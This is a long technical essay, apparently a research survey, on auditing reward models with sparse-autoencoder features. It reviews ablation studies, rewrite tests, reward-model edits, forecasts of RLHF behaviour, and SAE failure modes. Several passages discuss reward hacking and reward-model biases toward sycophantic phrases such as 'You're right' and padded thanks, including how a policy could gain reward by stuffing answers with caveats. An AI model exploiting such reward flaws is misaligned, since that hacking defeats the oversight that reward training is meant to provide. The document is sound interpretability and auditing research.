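Editing the text and ablating the feature may also give different results. If ablation changes scores but adding thanks doesn't, the feature's label is probably wrong, or the added words also activate other features that cancel the effect. If adding thanks raises the score while the feature stays inactive, the model rewards thanks through something other than this feature, and ablating it won't remove the preference.

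### An early audit of a weak model

Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann tested features on new text in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. Their preference model was built on GPT-J, an older open language model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues.

They scored about 155,000 preference pairs, after removing very long ones, and kept the 2,000 with the largest reward differences. They used an SAE with about 32,000 features at each of six layers, and shortlisted 300 features by attribution patching with four steps of integrated gradients. They then ablated the 300 one at a time, which took about a hundredth of the computation needed to ablate all 32,000. For the features with the largest effects when ablated, they read the texts whose scores changed most, guessed what each feature represented, and wrote short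 answers to test the guess.

The 2,000 pairs are just over 1% of the data, chosen because the model's preference was strongest on them. Features that matter for closer decisions could easily be missing from the shortlist. If the ranking used the chosen score minus the rejected score, the sample also left out the model's worst mistakes, where a misplaced preference would be easiest to see.

The reward model was poor. Its mean reward difference was 1.36 on the roughly 136,000 pairs it was trained on, but only 1.04 on the full dataset of 156,000. If both figures are right, the mean on the other 20,000 pairs was about −1.1, so the model scored the rejected answer higher on average. Riggs called the model "very dumb" and thought a preference model behind ChatGPT was very unlikely to have the same faults. The study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence about current reward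 models.

### What the handwritten answers showed

The table summarises the five main findings. The gap is the difference in score between answers with and without the phrase or pattern.

| Phrase or pattern | Effect on the score | Features ablated | How much of the gap ablation closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lower | 1 | Part |
| Repeating an earlier answer | Lower | 2 | Most |
| URLs | Lower | 1, then 5 | Not enough to close it in either test |
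| "Thank you. No problem!" | Higher | 4 | All of it in two padded answers, but not in the others |
| "You're right" and "I stand corrected" | Higher | 3 | Part |

On one preference pair, ablating the "I don't know" feature raised the chosen answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected answer's score didn't change, because the feature was inactive there. In the handwritten test, "I don't know" was the intended answer but scored −7.19, below a "yo mama" joke and an irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France. Ablation raised the score of every answer on which the feature was active. Punctuation caused some of the remaining gap.

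For repeated text, Riggs and Brinkmann compared four acceptable replies in a conversation where the assistant had already answered once. Ablating one feature closed most of the gap between the replies' scores. Also ablating a second feature, which was active on punctuation after repeated text, made three of the four replies score about the same. They then averaged over five questions and four paraphrases of each answer. Ablation had its largest effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases, and none on unrelated answers, as expected from a repetition feature. This pattern supports the label better than any single example could, but ablating the next few features as well still didn't close the whole gap.

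The model scored answers with made-up URLs lower than the same irrelevant fact about Paris. Several features responded to parts of a web address, such as the characters after "https" or the slash after ".com". Ablating the top five together did not eliminate the score gap.

The "No problem" feature was active only after "Thank you", so the researchers added both phrases to correct answers, which raised their scores. The four features they ablated responded to the phrases and the punctuation around them. The three control answers didn't change.

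Scores rose especially sharply when an answer told the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong. The effect also appeared with questions about the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Of the five findings, this is probably the most worrying for training, because chatbots often write such phrases, so a policy would have many chances to learn from the higher scores.

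The failures involved features active on famous people's names and film titles. Ablating these features changed the score, but Riggs couldn't find a prompt edit that used them to raise it. He suspected that they responded to items in a list instead, but didn't test this. He added the failures to the study's main takeaways after a reader asked whether there had been any. An audit should report failures from the start, because a reader can't judge five confirmed features without knowing how many others the auditor tried.

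The evidence for the text effects is stronger than the evidence for the features behind them. Anyone can check a text effect by rescoring an answer that ends with "You're right", but ablating the features explained the whole gap in only a few cases. The tests also used only single-turn texts under 100 tokens, and the researchers didn't check whether the effects hold in longer answers.

### Tracing a preference to the training data

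A reader of the study counted phrases in the training dialogues. Only the chosen answer contained "https://" in 199 pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 940. For "I don't know", the counts were 165 and 230.

If a reward model's only input were whether each answer contained "https://", a penalty of ln(940/199) ≈ 1.55 would minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on these counts. For "I don't know", the penalty would be ln(230/165) ≈ 0.33. The data therefore support a strong penalty for URLs but only a weak one for "I don't know". The rise of 1.23 from ablating the "I don't know" feature is much larger than 0.33, but it comes from an example picked for its large effect, so the typical effect may be closer to 0.33.

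The counts don't show why people rejected answers with URLs. The answers may have contained invented links, for instance, in which case the model learned a reasonable rule and applied it to real links too. Searching the training data is still a quick and useful check, because it can show whether annotators' choices plainly support a preference or whether the preference needs another explanation.

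The reader also suggested looking at pairs where the rule is wrong, such as the 199 with a URL only in the chosen answer. If the URL feature is inactive on these pairs, it may represent something narrower than URLs. If it is active but the model still prefers the chosen answer, other features must outweigh it. If the model confidently prefers the rejected answer, it may have learned a crude rule.

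He also suggested that the handwritten answers might be too unlike the training data to show how the model scores ordinary ones. Riggs agreed that this was probably true of "Thank you. No problem!". As far as he knew, the assistant never said both phrases in the training dialogues, and said something like "No problem!" only after the user had said "Thank you". The padding test therefore shows that unusual text can fool the model, but not that thanks affect how it scores ordinary answers.

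### Why clean edits are hard

To test a feature for exclamation marks, an auditor could delete them or replace them with full stops, and the two edits might change the score by different amounts. Shortening an answer also removes the punctuation at the ends of the deleted sentences, which may itself change the score. Riggs and Brinkmann propose first finding the features that matter for the reward, then checking which of them each edit switches on or off. An auditor who wants to test length could then discard edits that also change a punctuation feature.

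Control edits help even without an SAE. Suppose a plain answer scores 2.0, the same answer with "Thank you. No problem!" added scores 5.0, and one with neutral padding of equal length scores 2.6. Added text alone then accounts for 0.6 of the 3.0-point increase, which leaves 2.4 for the thanks. The neutral padding needs similar punctuation and a similar position in the answer, because differences in either could also affect the score.

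A script can delete headings cleanly, but changing a trait such as honesty or step-by-step reasoning takes a rewrite, usually by a language model.

### RewardExplainer's two-way test

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use rewrites to test explanations that a language model proposes. Their method needs no SAE. Given a prompt and two answers that a reward model has scored, the explainer names behaviours that might account for the higher score, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". A second language model then makes two edits:

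- ADD puts the behaviour into the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score.
- REMOVE takes it out of the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score.

A language model first finds the phrases that show the behaviour, so the edits can stay close to them. An explanation passes if both scores move in the expected direction.

The researchers first trained explainers to imitate GPT-4o, using 4,825 examples. They then generated explanations for 4,000 more answer pairs and trained the explainers to prefer those that passed the test over those that didn't. On 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each, fewer than half of the trained explainers' explanations passed (38% to 48%, depending on the reward model and the explainer). GPT-4o's explanations passed 35% to 38% of the time.

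Testing both the addition and the removal of a behaviour is better than testing a single edit. But a reward model that simply scores longer answers higher could still pass both tests, because adding a behaviour often lengthens the answer and removing it often shortens it.

The choice of answers also biases the test, which tries to raise the lower score and lower the higher one. An explanation can pass without being right, because almost any competent rewrite may improve a bad answer and almost any careless edit may damage a good one. He and colleagues used random edits for comparison, but only to measure how well each method preserved the text. Scoring those edits with the reward model would also have shown how often an irrelevant edit passes.

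Three examples from their check of rewrite quality show the difficulty:

| Behaviour | Change in score from ADD | What else ADD changed | Change in score from REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the source of the information | +1.20 | Corrected "system" to "systems" | −1.40 |
| Answers before giving context | +2.73 | Stated clearly that cattle cannot fly, which the original had muddled | −1.31 |
| Asks which type of wave the user means | +2.47 | Replaced an irrelevant question about the moon | −0.31 |

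In the last example, REMOVE deleted only the sentence inviting the user to specify a type of wave, and the score fell by 0.31, about an eighth of the increase from ADD. Most of that increase may therefore have come from losing the irrelevant question, or from the answers being different. Language-model judges gave the rewrites in this check an average of more than 9 out of 10 for making minimal edits, so a high grade doesn't rule out such side effects.

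The pass mark also ignores the size of the change, so an increase of 0.001 counts as much as one of 2.73. An auditor could correct for the editor's habits by rewriting twice, first removing a behaviour and then putting it back, and comparing the two rewritten versions, since both would have passed through the editor. He et al. cite an earlier method with this double-rewrite correction but don't use one.

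### New prompts, controls and enough pairs

Testing too few pairs can produce implausibly large effect sizes. The built-in bias probes in Nadaf's reward-lens library compare one to three pairs per trait and report Cohen's d, the mean difference in score divided by the standard deviation. For sycophancy, with two pairs, d was −5.82 on Skywork and −11.92 on ArmoRM. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. For repetition, with one pair, d was infinite on both models because there was no variation to divide by.

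Such values mean little. Suppose the scores in two pairs fall by 2.0 and 2.4 when an answer becomes more sycophantic. The mean change is −2.2 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so d is about −7.8. But the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from −4.7 to +0.3, which includes zero. If the scores had fallen by 2.0 and 4.0 instead, the average drop would be larger, but d would be only about −2.1. Nadaf warns that the probes are too small and recommends using 10 to 30 times as many pairs and reporting confidence intervals.

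With more than about 30 pairs, the 95% margin of error on a mean effect is roughly

1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the effect across pairs and n is the number of pairs. If s is 1.5 and the auditor wants a margin of 0.2, that takes about 216 pairs. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

Fourteen versions of an answer about Paris don't count as fourteen independent pairs. When He et al. compare their explainer with GPT-4o, they correctly resample whole answer pairs rather than single explanations, because the three explanations for a pair depend on the same texts. For one reward model, their explainer's pass rate was 5.6 to 6.8 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's across three training runs, and all three confidence intervals excluded zero.

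An auditor should test each finding on prompts that were not used to choose or name the feature. The tests should resemble what the policy will see in training, including long answers and multi-turn conversations. The auditor should also report how many findings were tested, since some may pass by chance.

Random features provide a control for the whole procedure. The auditor mixes the shortlisted features with matched random ones, as in the steering controls, and gives each feature's example texts to someone who doesn't know which features are random. That person labels every feature and writes an edit to test each label. If edits based on random features change the score as often as edits based on shortlisted ones, the shortlist is no better than a random selection. The auditor should run the ablation step on both groups too, because ablating any feature that the edit happens to activate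 may close a little of the gap.

### Edited reward models without trained policies

The most direct test of the training claim would be to edit a feature in a reward model, train one policy on the original and another on the edited version, and compare their outputs. In April 2026, Nadaf listed this "edit-and-retrain" experiment as still to be done. SteerRM reports benchmark accuracy but no policy training. He and colleagues fine-tune reward models on examples of the biases they find, but don't train a policy with the fine-tuned models.

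Another recent method edits the reward direction itself. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, collected matched answers, one good and one with a single planted fault, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. For the three or four kinds of fault that each reward model handled worst, they found the pairs on which the model preferred the faulty answer and averaged the difference in final activations. This gives one direction per kind of fault. They then removed those directions from w_r:

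w_new = w_r − α P w_r

where P projects a vector onto the space spanned by the fault directions and α sets the strength of the edit. With α = 1, moving an activation along a fault direction no longer changes the score. Across eight reward models, the share of targeted pairs on which the model preferred the good answer rose by 15 to 36 points.

The strengths chosen for the models were all above 1, ranging from 1.10 to 2.50. At 2.50, a movement along a fault direction that used to add 1 point now subtracts 1.5, so the edited model penalises the direction instead of ignoring it. That may be harmless when ranking a fixed set of answers, but during training a policy could gain reward by moving as far as possible the other way, for example by filling its answers with caveats. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't study what happens when developers use the edited models for training or to select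 answers.

There is little evidence on how SAE edits to a reward model affect selection or trained behaviour. Song and colleagues used adjusted scores to choose reasoning steps during a search, and accuracy rose by a few points. Liu, Li and colleagues trained policies on data filtered by a reward model built from SAE directions, but they built that model from scratch, so the result doesn't show what editing an existing one would do.

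### Forecasting what a policy will learn

A different kind of edit gives much better evidence on how policies respond. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed how strongly a reward model favored four traits: headings and bold type, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. They retrained the model on pairs of answers, one with the trait and one with it deleted, and shifted the labels to raise or lower the trait's reward. They also retrained a placebo model in the same way, but with labels that kept the original preferences, so the comparison excludes the effects of retraining itself.

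They started from six versions of a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and trained each one for 200 steps against the placebo and against eight edited models, which makes 54 runs. Before any run, they forecast the changes with the formula

change in trait ≈ κ × average covariance of the trait with Δr

Here Δr is the edited model's score for an answer minus the old model's score, and κ is a constant for how far training moves the policy. The covariance is computed across answers to the same prompt. Suppose a policy writes four answers with 0, 2, 4 and 6 headings, and an edit changes their scores by 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. The covariance is −0.25, so the policy should write fewer headings. If all four answers had 5 headings, the covariance would be zero however much the edit penalised them, because training would have no differences in heading count to learn from.

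In two of the eight arms, both of which rewarded headings less and summaries more, many answers grew until they hit the length limit, so the main analysis uses the other six. For those six, 20 of the 24 forecasts had the same sign for every starting policy, and all 20 were correct. At least in this experiment, policies learned to produce more of what the edited models rewarded and less of what they penalised. The formula explained 82% of the response in headings, list markers and length.

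Wang and colleagues also tried a forecast based on text edits, using the average change in score when they deleted each trait and left every other character unchanged. It predicted the same 20 directions correctly but explained only 50% of the response. Most of the shortfall was in length, where it explained 7% and the covariance forecast explained 84%. Answers with more headings tend to be longer, and models that rewarded headings more also gave higher scores to those longer answers. A clean edit excludes this link by design, so it suits testing what a feature represents but not predicting what a policy will do.

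Deleting one trait at a time also understates the effect of traits that substitute for each other. Deleting headings and bold type lowered the original model's scores by 0.174 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered them by 0.028, but deleting all three lowered them by 0.485. As with ablation, an auditor should test similar traits together.

Policies moved much less than the equilibrium formula for RLHF predicts. With a penalty of β = 0.005, κ should be 1/β = 200, but the fitted values after 200 steps were between 41 and 49. In longer runs, the response levelled off below the predicted level. An auditor who uses this optimal-policy formula to predict behaviour from a reward difference will therefore tend to overestimate the change.

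Forecasting whether an edit improves the policy was harder. Wang and colleagues measured reward hacking as the gap between the reward model's score and the average score from two stronger reward models. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six edits almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the edits that had looked best early on tended to look worst. Policies moved furthest, up to three times as far as predicted, after edits that lowered the reward for headings. This is a concern for SAE audits, because auditors who ablate a formatting feature are usually trying to lower the reward for that formatting. When the researchers replaced the whole reward model with one of three better ones, the ranking didn't reverse.

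They tested one small policy and traits that a script can delete, and they changed the reward model by retraining it rather than by editing its features. But the forecast needs only answers from the current policy and scores from both reward models, so an auditor could apply it to an SAE edit. The auditor would sample about 16 answers to each of 200 prompts, score them with and without the Markdown feature ablated, and compute the covariance of the score change with heading count, length and any other trait of interest. If the score change has almost no covariance with heading count but a large covariance with length, the edit will probably change the length of the policy's answers but have little effect on their formatting. The forecast would still need checking against a real training run that lasts well beyond 30 steps.

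## Missing, split, unstable and mislabelled features

An auditor can run every test described so far correctly and still be wrong about the reward model, because the tests only cover the features in the SAE's dictionary. The dictionary may lack the concept the auditor is looking for, split it over several features, contain it in one training run but not the next, or label it wrongly. The main experiments on missing features, absorption and random seeds used language models, image models or synthetic data, so they show what can go wrong in an audit of a reward model but not how often it does.

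### Concepts without a feature

SAE training favours features for common concepts because they lower the average reconstruction error much more than features for rare ones do. Failing to reconstruct a concept that appears on one token in a million hardly changes that error.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this on synthetic activations built from known directions. They combined 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, the most common directions could be up to 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but a TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions and the other three types 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. When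 every direction was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, while a variant that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens, rather than for each token, recovered 3 of the 3,200. The synthetic directions were independent of each other, unlike concepts in real text, so these percentages don't carry over to a real model.

If self-harm instructions rarely appeared in an SAE's training data, its dictionary would probably have no feature for them, whether or not the reward model rewards them. An auditor who searches for such a feature and finds none therefore has little evidence that the model doesn't reward them.

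A larger dictionary helps only partly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) took features from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features and added them one at a time to an SAE with 768. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so they held information that the smaller dictionary had missed. Each doubling of the dictionary, up to 12,288 features, added more features of this kind.

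The scale of the SAE's inputs also affects which concepts it finds. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied activations near a linear output layer that amplifies some directions 100 times as much as others. In one synthetic test, SAEs trained on the amplified values matched the known factors with an average cosine of 0.506, compared with 0.913 when the researchers first undid the amplification. When the factors were generated differently, SAEs trained on the amplified values did better (0.836 compared with 0.482). A scalar reward head has only one output, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. But the gains in the final norm could have a similar effect, so SAEs trained before and after the norm may well find different concepts.

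Before reporting that a concept is absent, the auditor can collect a few hundred answers with the concept and a few hundred without it, and train a linear classifier, or probe, on the activations. If the probe detects the concept in new answers and no small group of features does, the dictionary is missing it, and the failed search is not evidence about the reward model. The concept may be in the reconstruction error, and the auditor can directly measure that error's effect on the reward difference.

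### General features with gaps

When one concept implies another, as tables imply formatting, training tends to produce a table feature that includes the formatting direction and a formatting feature that switches off on tables. This happens because one combined feature is sparser than two separate ones. Let f and t be perpendicular unit vectors for formatting and tables. Two separate features reconstruct f + t with activations of 1 each, giving an L1 penalty of 2. A single feature with direction (f + t)/√2 reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, giving a penalty of about 1.41 with only one feature active.

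Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They trained an SAE with four features on four synthetic directions. The SAE recovered all four when the directions were independent. But when the second direction appeared only together with the first, the first feature switched off whenever the second direction was active.

They then looked for the effect in Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words. At layer 3, one Gemma Scope feature looked like a detector for words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the first feature's, but its activation was about five times as high. Ablating the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first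 letter. When they removed the probe's direction from the feature before ablating it, the ablation no longer reduced that ability.

In a reward model, absorption can lead an auditor to report the wrong sign for a feature's effect on reward. Suppose w_r · f = 0.5 and w_r · t = −0.1, so the model rewards formatting in general and slightly penalises tables. The merged feature contributes √2 × (0.5 − 0.1)/√2 = 0.4. An auditor who reads it as a table feature will report that the model rewards tables in particular. The formatting feature is inactive on tables, so checking it there won't reveal the mistake.

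Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found it more often in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it only counts cases where the main features are completely inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several features share the general concept.

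To look for absorption in a reward model, an auditor can train a probe for formatting and examine the answers where the probe detects formatting but the formatting feature misses it. On those answers, the auditor should rank the other features by activation times cosine with the probe. Ranking by cosine alone could easily have missed the "short" feature. Another approach is to train an SAE that learns subspaces as well as single directions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares such SAEs with ordinary ones on first letters and on families of concepts, and the latter are closer to what a reward audit needs.

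### Split and combined features

A dictionary can also split one concept among several features. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. This kind of splitting is harmless if the auditor notices it.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.60 to any answer with headings, and its SAE has three heading features, one active in essays, one in recipes and one in programming guides. The auditor tests 300 pairs, 100 of each kind. Ablating the essay feature removes the whole bonus from the essays but doesn't affect the other answers, so the average bonus falls by 0.20. The auditor may report that headings explain a third of the bonus and look for another cause of the remaining 0.40, even though ablating all three features would remove the entire bonus.

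The three separate effects add up to 0.60 here. This distinguishes splitting from redundancy in the model's own computation, where the separate effects can all be zero. The auditor can also plot the effect for each pair. A feature that removes 0.60 from some pairs and nothing from others probably covers only part of the concept. Splitting may be one reason SteerRM left most of the format bias in place.

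To find the missing parts, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. They count a split when an extra feature adds more than 0.03 to the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines false alarms and misses. An auditor can use the same method on answers with and without headings, then ablate all the resulting features at once.

Larger dictionaries can combine concepts as well as split them. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine features can describe each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time, so training for sparsity favours the larger dictionary. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and found that a feature for Einstein broke down into parts for "scientist",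 "Germany" and "famous person".

A combined feature in a reward model might be active on polite refusals. If ablating it lowers a polite refusal's score, the auditor can't tell whether the model rewards the politeness or the refusal. Scoring a blunt refusal and a polite answer that doesn't refuse would separate the two. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Shi and colleagues compared dictionary sizes on a reward model but didn't check whether the same concepts appeared in each.

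### The same data with another seed

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other, and called it shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Only 30% of features were shared for an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with about 33,000 features on the smaller Pythia 160M. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a Pythia dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

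Many of the unshared features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the SAE trained with the other seed responded to characters inside foreign words. Two auditors who train SAEs on the same reward model could therefore produce different lists of its features, both with convincing labels.

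Agreement between SAEs can also mislead. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Finding a similar feature in two neighbouring layers of Gemma Scope is therefore weak evidence that training with a different seed would produce it too.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more reassuring results. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. They again used a cosine threshold of 0.7, but compared only decoder directions. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The results differed greatly between types of SAE. The table compares three types with similar numbers of active features, and all other values are percentages.

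| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4 | 62.0 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |

Shi and colleagues' reward-model SAEs and the SAE inside SARM are TopK, the least stable of the three types. More training reduces instability only up to a point, since about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

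The unstable features seemed to matter little, however. Removing them raised GPT-2's prediction loss much less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many to offset their less frequent activation. The unstable features from different runs also lay in much the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs often find the same region of activation space but divide it differently.

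I wouldn't rely on this to audit formatting. Unstable features were more often about substrings, capital letters and punctuation, which is close to what SteerRM and similar methods look for. Such features may have little effect on next-word prediction but a large effect on the score of a reward model that overvalues formatting.

The cosine threshold may also be too lenient. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compared features' effects as well as their directions. Li ablated a feature in an image model, ablated its match from another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or took them from an SAE whose directions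 stayed random.

At the edited layer, Li measures the mismatch between two features as

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between their decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between their activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their activation sizes. Li predicts a pass if the error is at most 0.25, which was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first test images. With identical activations (r = ρ = 1) and c = 0.7, the error is 0.6. A pair that counts as shared in the language-model studies can therefore be far from interchangeable, and would need a cosine of at least 0.875 to meet Li's limit. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related point about matching: encoder and decoder directions can agree on which features are partners even when few of the partners are closely aligned.

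A reward model makes the comparison simpler, because its output is one number. An auditor can train three SAEs with different seeds, find the Markdown features in each, and ablate each group. If the Markdown bonus falls by 0.30, 0.28 and 0.33, the finding doesn't depend on the seed, even if the individual features don't match. If it falls by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.41, the auditor shouldn't report the result from one SAE as a fact about the model. Auditors who use a published SAE usually have only one seed, so they can't run this check.

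### Comparisons with random dictionaries

If an SAE with random parts scores about as well as a fully trained one, a good score doesn't show that training found the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with three baselines. In the frozen decoder baseline, every decoder direction keeps its random starting value while the encoder learns. In the frozen encoder baseline, the decoder learns while the encoder stays at its random starting values, except for the thresholds at which features become active, which can still adjust. In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, decoder directions can move only as long as their cosine similarity with their starting values stays at or above 0.8.

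The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, averaged over three seeds. Probing measures how accurately the best one or five features detect a concept such as sentiment, where guessing gives 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
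|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at causal editing. Automatic descriptions of its features predicted where they were active with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the trained SAE. All three baselines did worse than the trained SAE at reconstruction and at probing with five features.

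Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. Their main comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each score, so it combines the frozen decoder's probing result with the soft-frozen decoder's editing result. Across two models and several layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 of single-feature probing and 20 of 30 of causal editing. At layer 19 of one model, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on causal editing, so the test could hardly distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones there. The soft-frozen decoder is also not very random, because its directions can turn by up to 37 degrees and its encoder is trained.

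The result for descriptions is harder to dismiss, because random language models give a similar one. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, which found that SAEs trained on language models with random weights can still yield plausible descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a random GPT-2, description scores were again high, but few of the features reappeared under other seeds. Of the two measures, only reappearance across seeds distinguished the trained model from the random one.

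Random controls are the only test in this group that researchers have run on reward models, and they measured only accuracy. SARM and SparseRM both stayed fairly accurate with random weights or directions, but these comparisons don't show whether feature labels or ablation effects would differ from those of a random control. An auditor could check by training a frozen-decoder SAE on the reward model and repeating the whole search. If ablating ten "Markdown" features lowers the bonus by 0.30 with the trained SAE and by 0.25 with the frozen one, most of the effect requires only that the activations contain information about Markdown, not that the SAE has found the reward model's own feature for it.

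### Choosing an SAE by its benchmark score

The tests that researchers use to rank SAEs are noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the main quality tests in *SAEBench* five times on one unchanged SAE. From the spread of the results, he calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be meaningful: 0.016 for automatic descriptions and 0.035 for probing with one feature. The gap of 0.03 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder in the table above is smaller than the probing threshold. Averaging over seeds, as Korznikov and colleagues did, reduces the noise, but some of their apparent ties may come from tests that are too insensitive to show a difference.

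Two tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, did worse. The first trains a classifier on deliberately biased data, ablates the features most associated with the bias, and measures how much of the bias disappears. The second measures whether ablating the features for one class damages that class's classifier more than others. When Chanin ablated 500 features, scores on both tests fell as the SAE trained longer, which would mean that training makes SAEs worse. On synthetic data with a known answer, scores on the first test were negatively correlated with true quality when many features were ablated.

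This matters for reward models because SteerRM and the preference instability study try to remove a bias by ablation. An auditor might pick the SAE with the best score for removing spurious correlations and end up with a worse SAE.

Chanin also trained four similar SAEs with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures clearly separated them: four of reconstruction, two versions of a probing test with 113 datasets, and one of causal editing. On several of the others, a different SAE scored best with each seed. An auditor choosing between similar SAEs should therefore rely on how well each one preserves reward differences on the pairs being audited.

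### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

A feature's label usually comes from the texts on which it is most active. Korznikov and colleagues follow the common procedure, using GPT-4o-mini to write a description from up to 15 of these texts. Another copy of the model then uses the description to predict whether the feature is active on each of 100 texts. The feature is active on half of them, and the other half are random texts on which it is inactive. The score is the share of correct predictions.

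A label can score well on this test and still be badly wrong. Suppose a feature labelled "bold text" is active only on product listings that contain bold type. These listings make up 1% of all texts, while 5% of all texts contain bold type. All 50 active texts contain bold type, so the guesses for them are correct. Only about two of the 50 random inactive texts contain it, so about 48 of those guesses are also correct. The label scores 0.98 even though the feature is inactive on four fifths of the texts with bold type. An auditor who trusts the label could mistake an effect on product listings for a general preference for bold type.

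Random texts are too easy as counterexamples. A better test uses texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature, and texts that nearly fit the label. For bold type, these could be a physics answer with bold terms and a product listing without any. The first kind matters because reading only the words that activate the "starts with S" feature, for example, would never have revealed that it misses "short".

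A feature's strongest activations can also be unrepresentative of the rest. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens. Its activation is 8 on 50 tokens, all in expressions of thanks, and 1 on the other 950, of which only 95 are in expressions of thanks. An auditor who reads the top 50 examples will label the feature "thanks". But the total activation is 400 + 950 = 1,350, and expressions of thanks account for only 400 + 95 = 495 of it, or 37%. In a linear model, most of the effect of ablating the feature would come from other text.

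To avoid this, an auditor can sample tokens in proportion to their activation, or to their estimated effect on the score, and have someone who hasn't seen the label describe them. Reading examples from several ranges of activation also shows where the label stops fitting.

Among the problems in this section, labelling errors have the most direct evidence from reward models. Examples include Riggs and Brinkmann's film-title features and the puzzling description of Shi and colleagues' top feature for safe answers. Riggs and Brinkmann tested their repetition features on paraphrases and unrelated answers, which is a good example of how to check a label against counterexamples.

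## Whether features find more than simpler audit methods

A reader of *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* asked whether the study needed an SAE, or whether Riggs would have found the same effects without one. Developers already look at answers that a reward model scores highly, notice that many are long or contain a thank-you, and test whether lengthening an answer or adding a thank-you raises its score. If the score rises for no good reason, they improve the training data. According to the reader, people at AI companies routinely find strong biases this way.

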